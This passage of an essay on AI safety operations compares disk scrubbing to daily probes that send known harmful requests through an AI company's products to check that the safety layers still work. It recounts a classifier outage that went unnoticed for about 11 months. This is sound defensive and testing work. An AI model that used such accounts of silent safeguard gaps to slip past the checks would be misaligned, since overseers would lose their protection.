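**Periodic checks for hidden faults.** Data storage has a well-tested version of this remedy, called scrubbing. Parts of a disk can become unreadable or hold the wrong data without anyone noticing until somebody needs the file. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that such silent faults occur five times as often as whole disks fail. A scrubbing system regularly reads all of its data, including files nobody has asked for, and repairs any damage while a good copy still exists. On average, a fault that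 appears at a random time stays hidden for half the interval between checks, which is six months with yearly checks and twelve hours with daily ones.

For an AI company, the simplest equivalent is to send a few known harmful requests through every product and interface each day and confirm that the layers respond. This requires almost no resources. The error that switched off Anthropic's biology classifiers on its contractor platforms lasted about 11 months, and a daily check there could have revealed it within a day. Such a check mainly restores pressure on the people who run the layers, because it tests whether the layers are in place.

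The core model needs a different testing schedule from a disk because its weights don't deteriorate while idle, so repeating the same test every day would mostly measure chance. Retesting is useful when the developer changes the weights, when customers start using the model for something new, and when attackers find a new technique. Running the core model on a sample of the requests that a filter normally diverts would be the closest equivalent to scrubbing files that nobody has opened.
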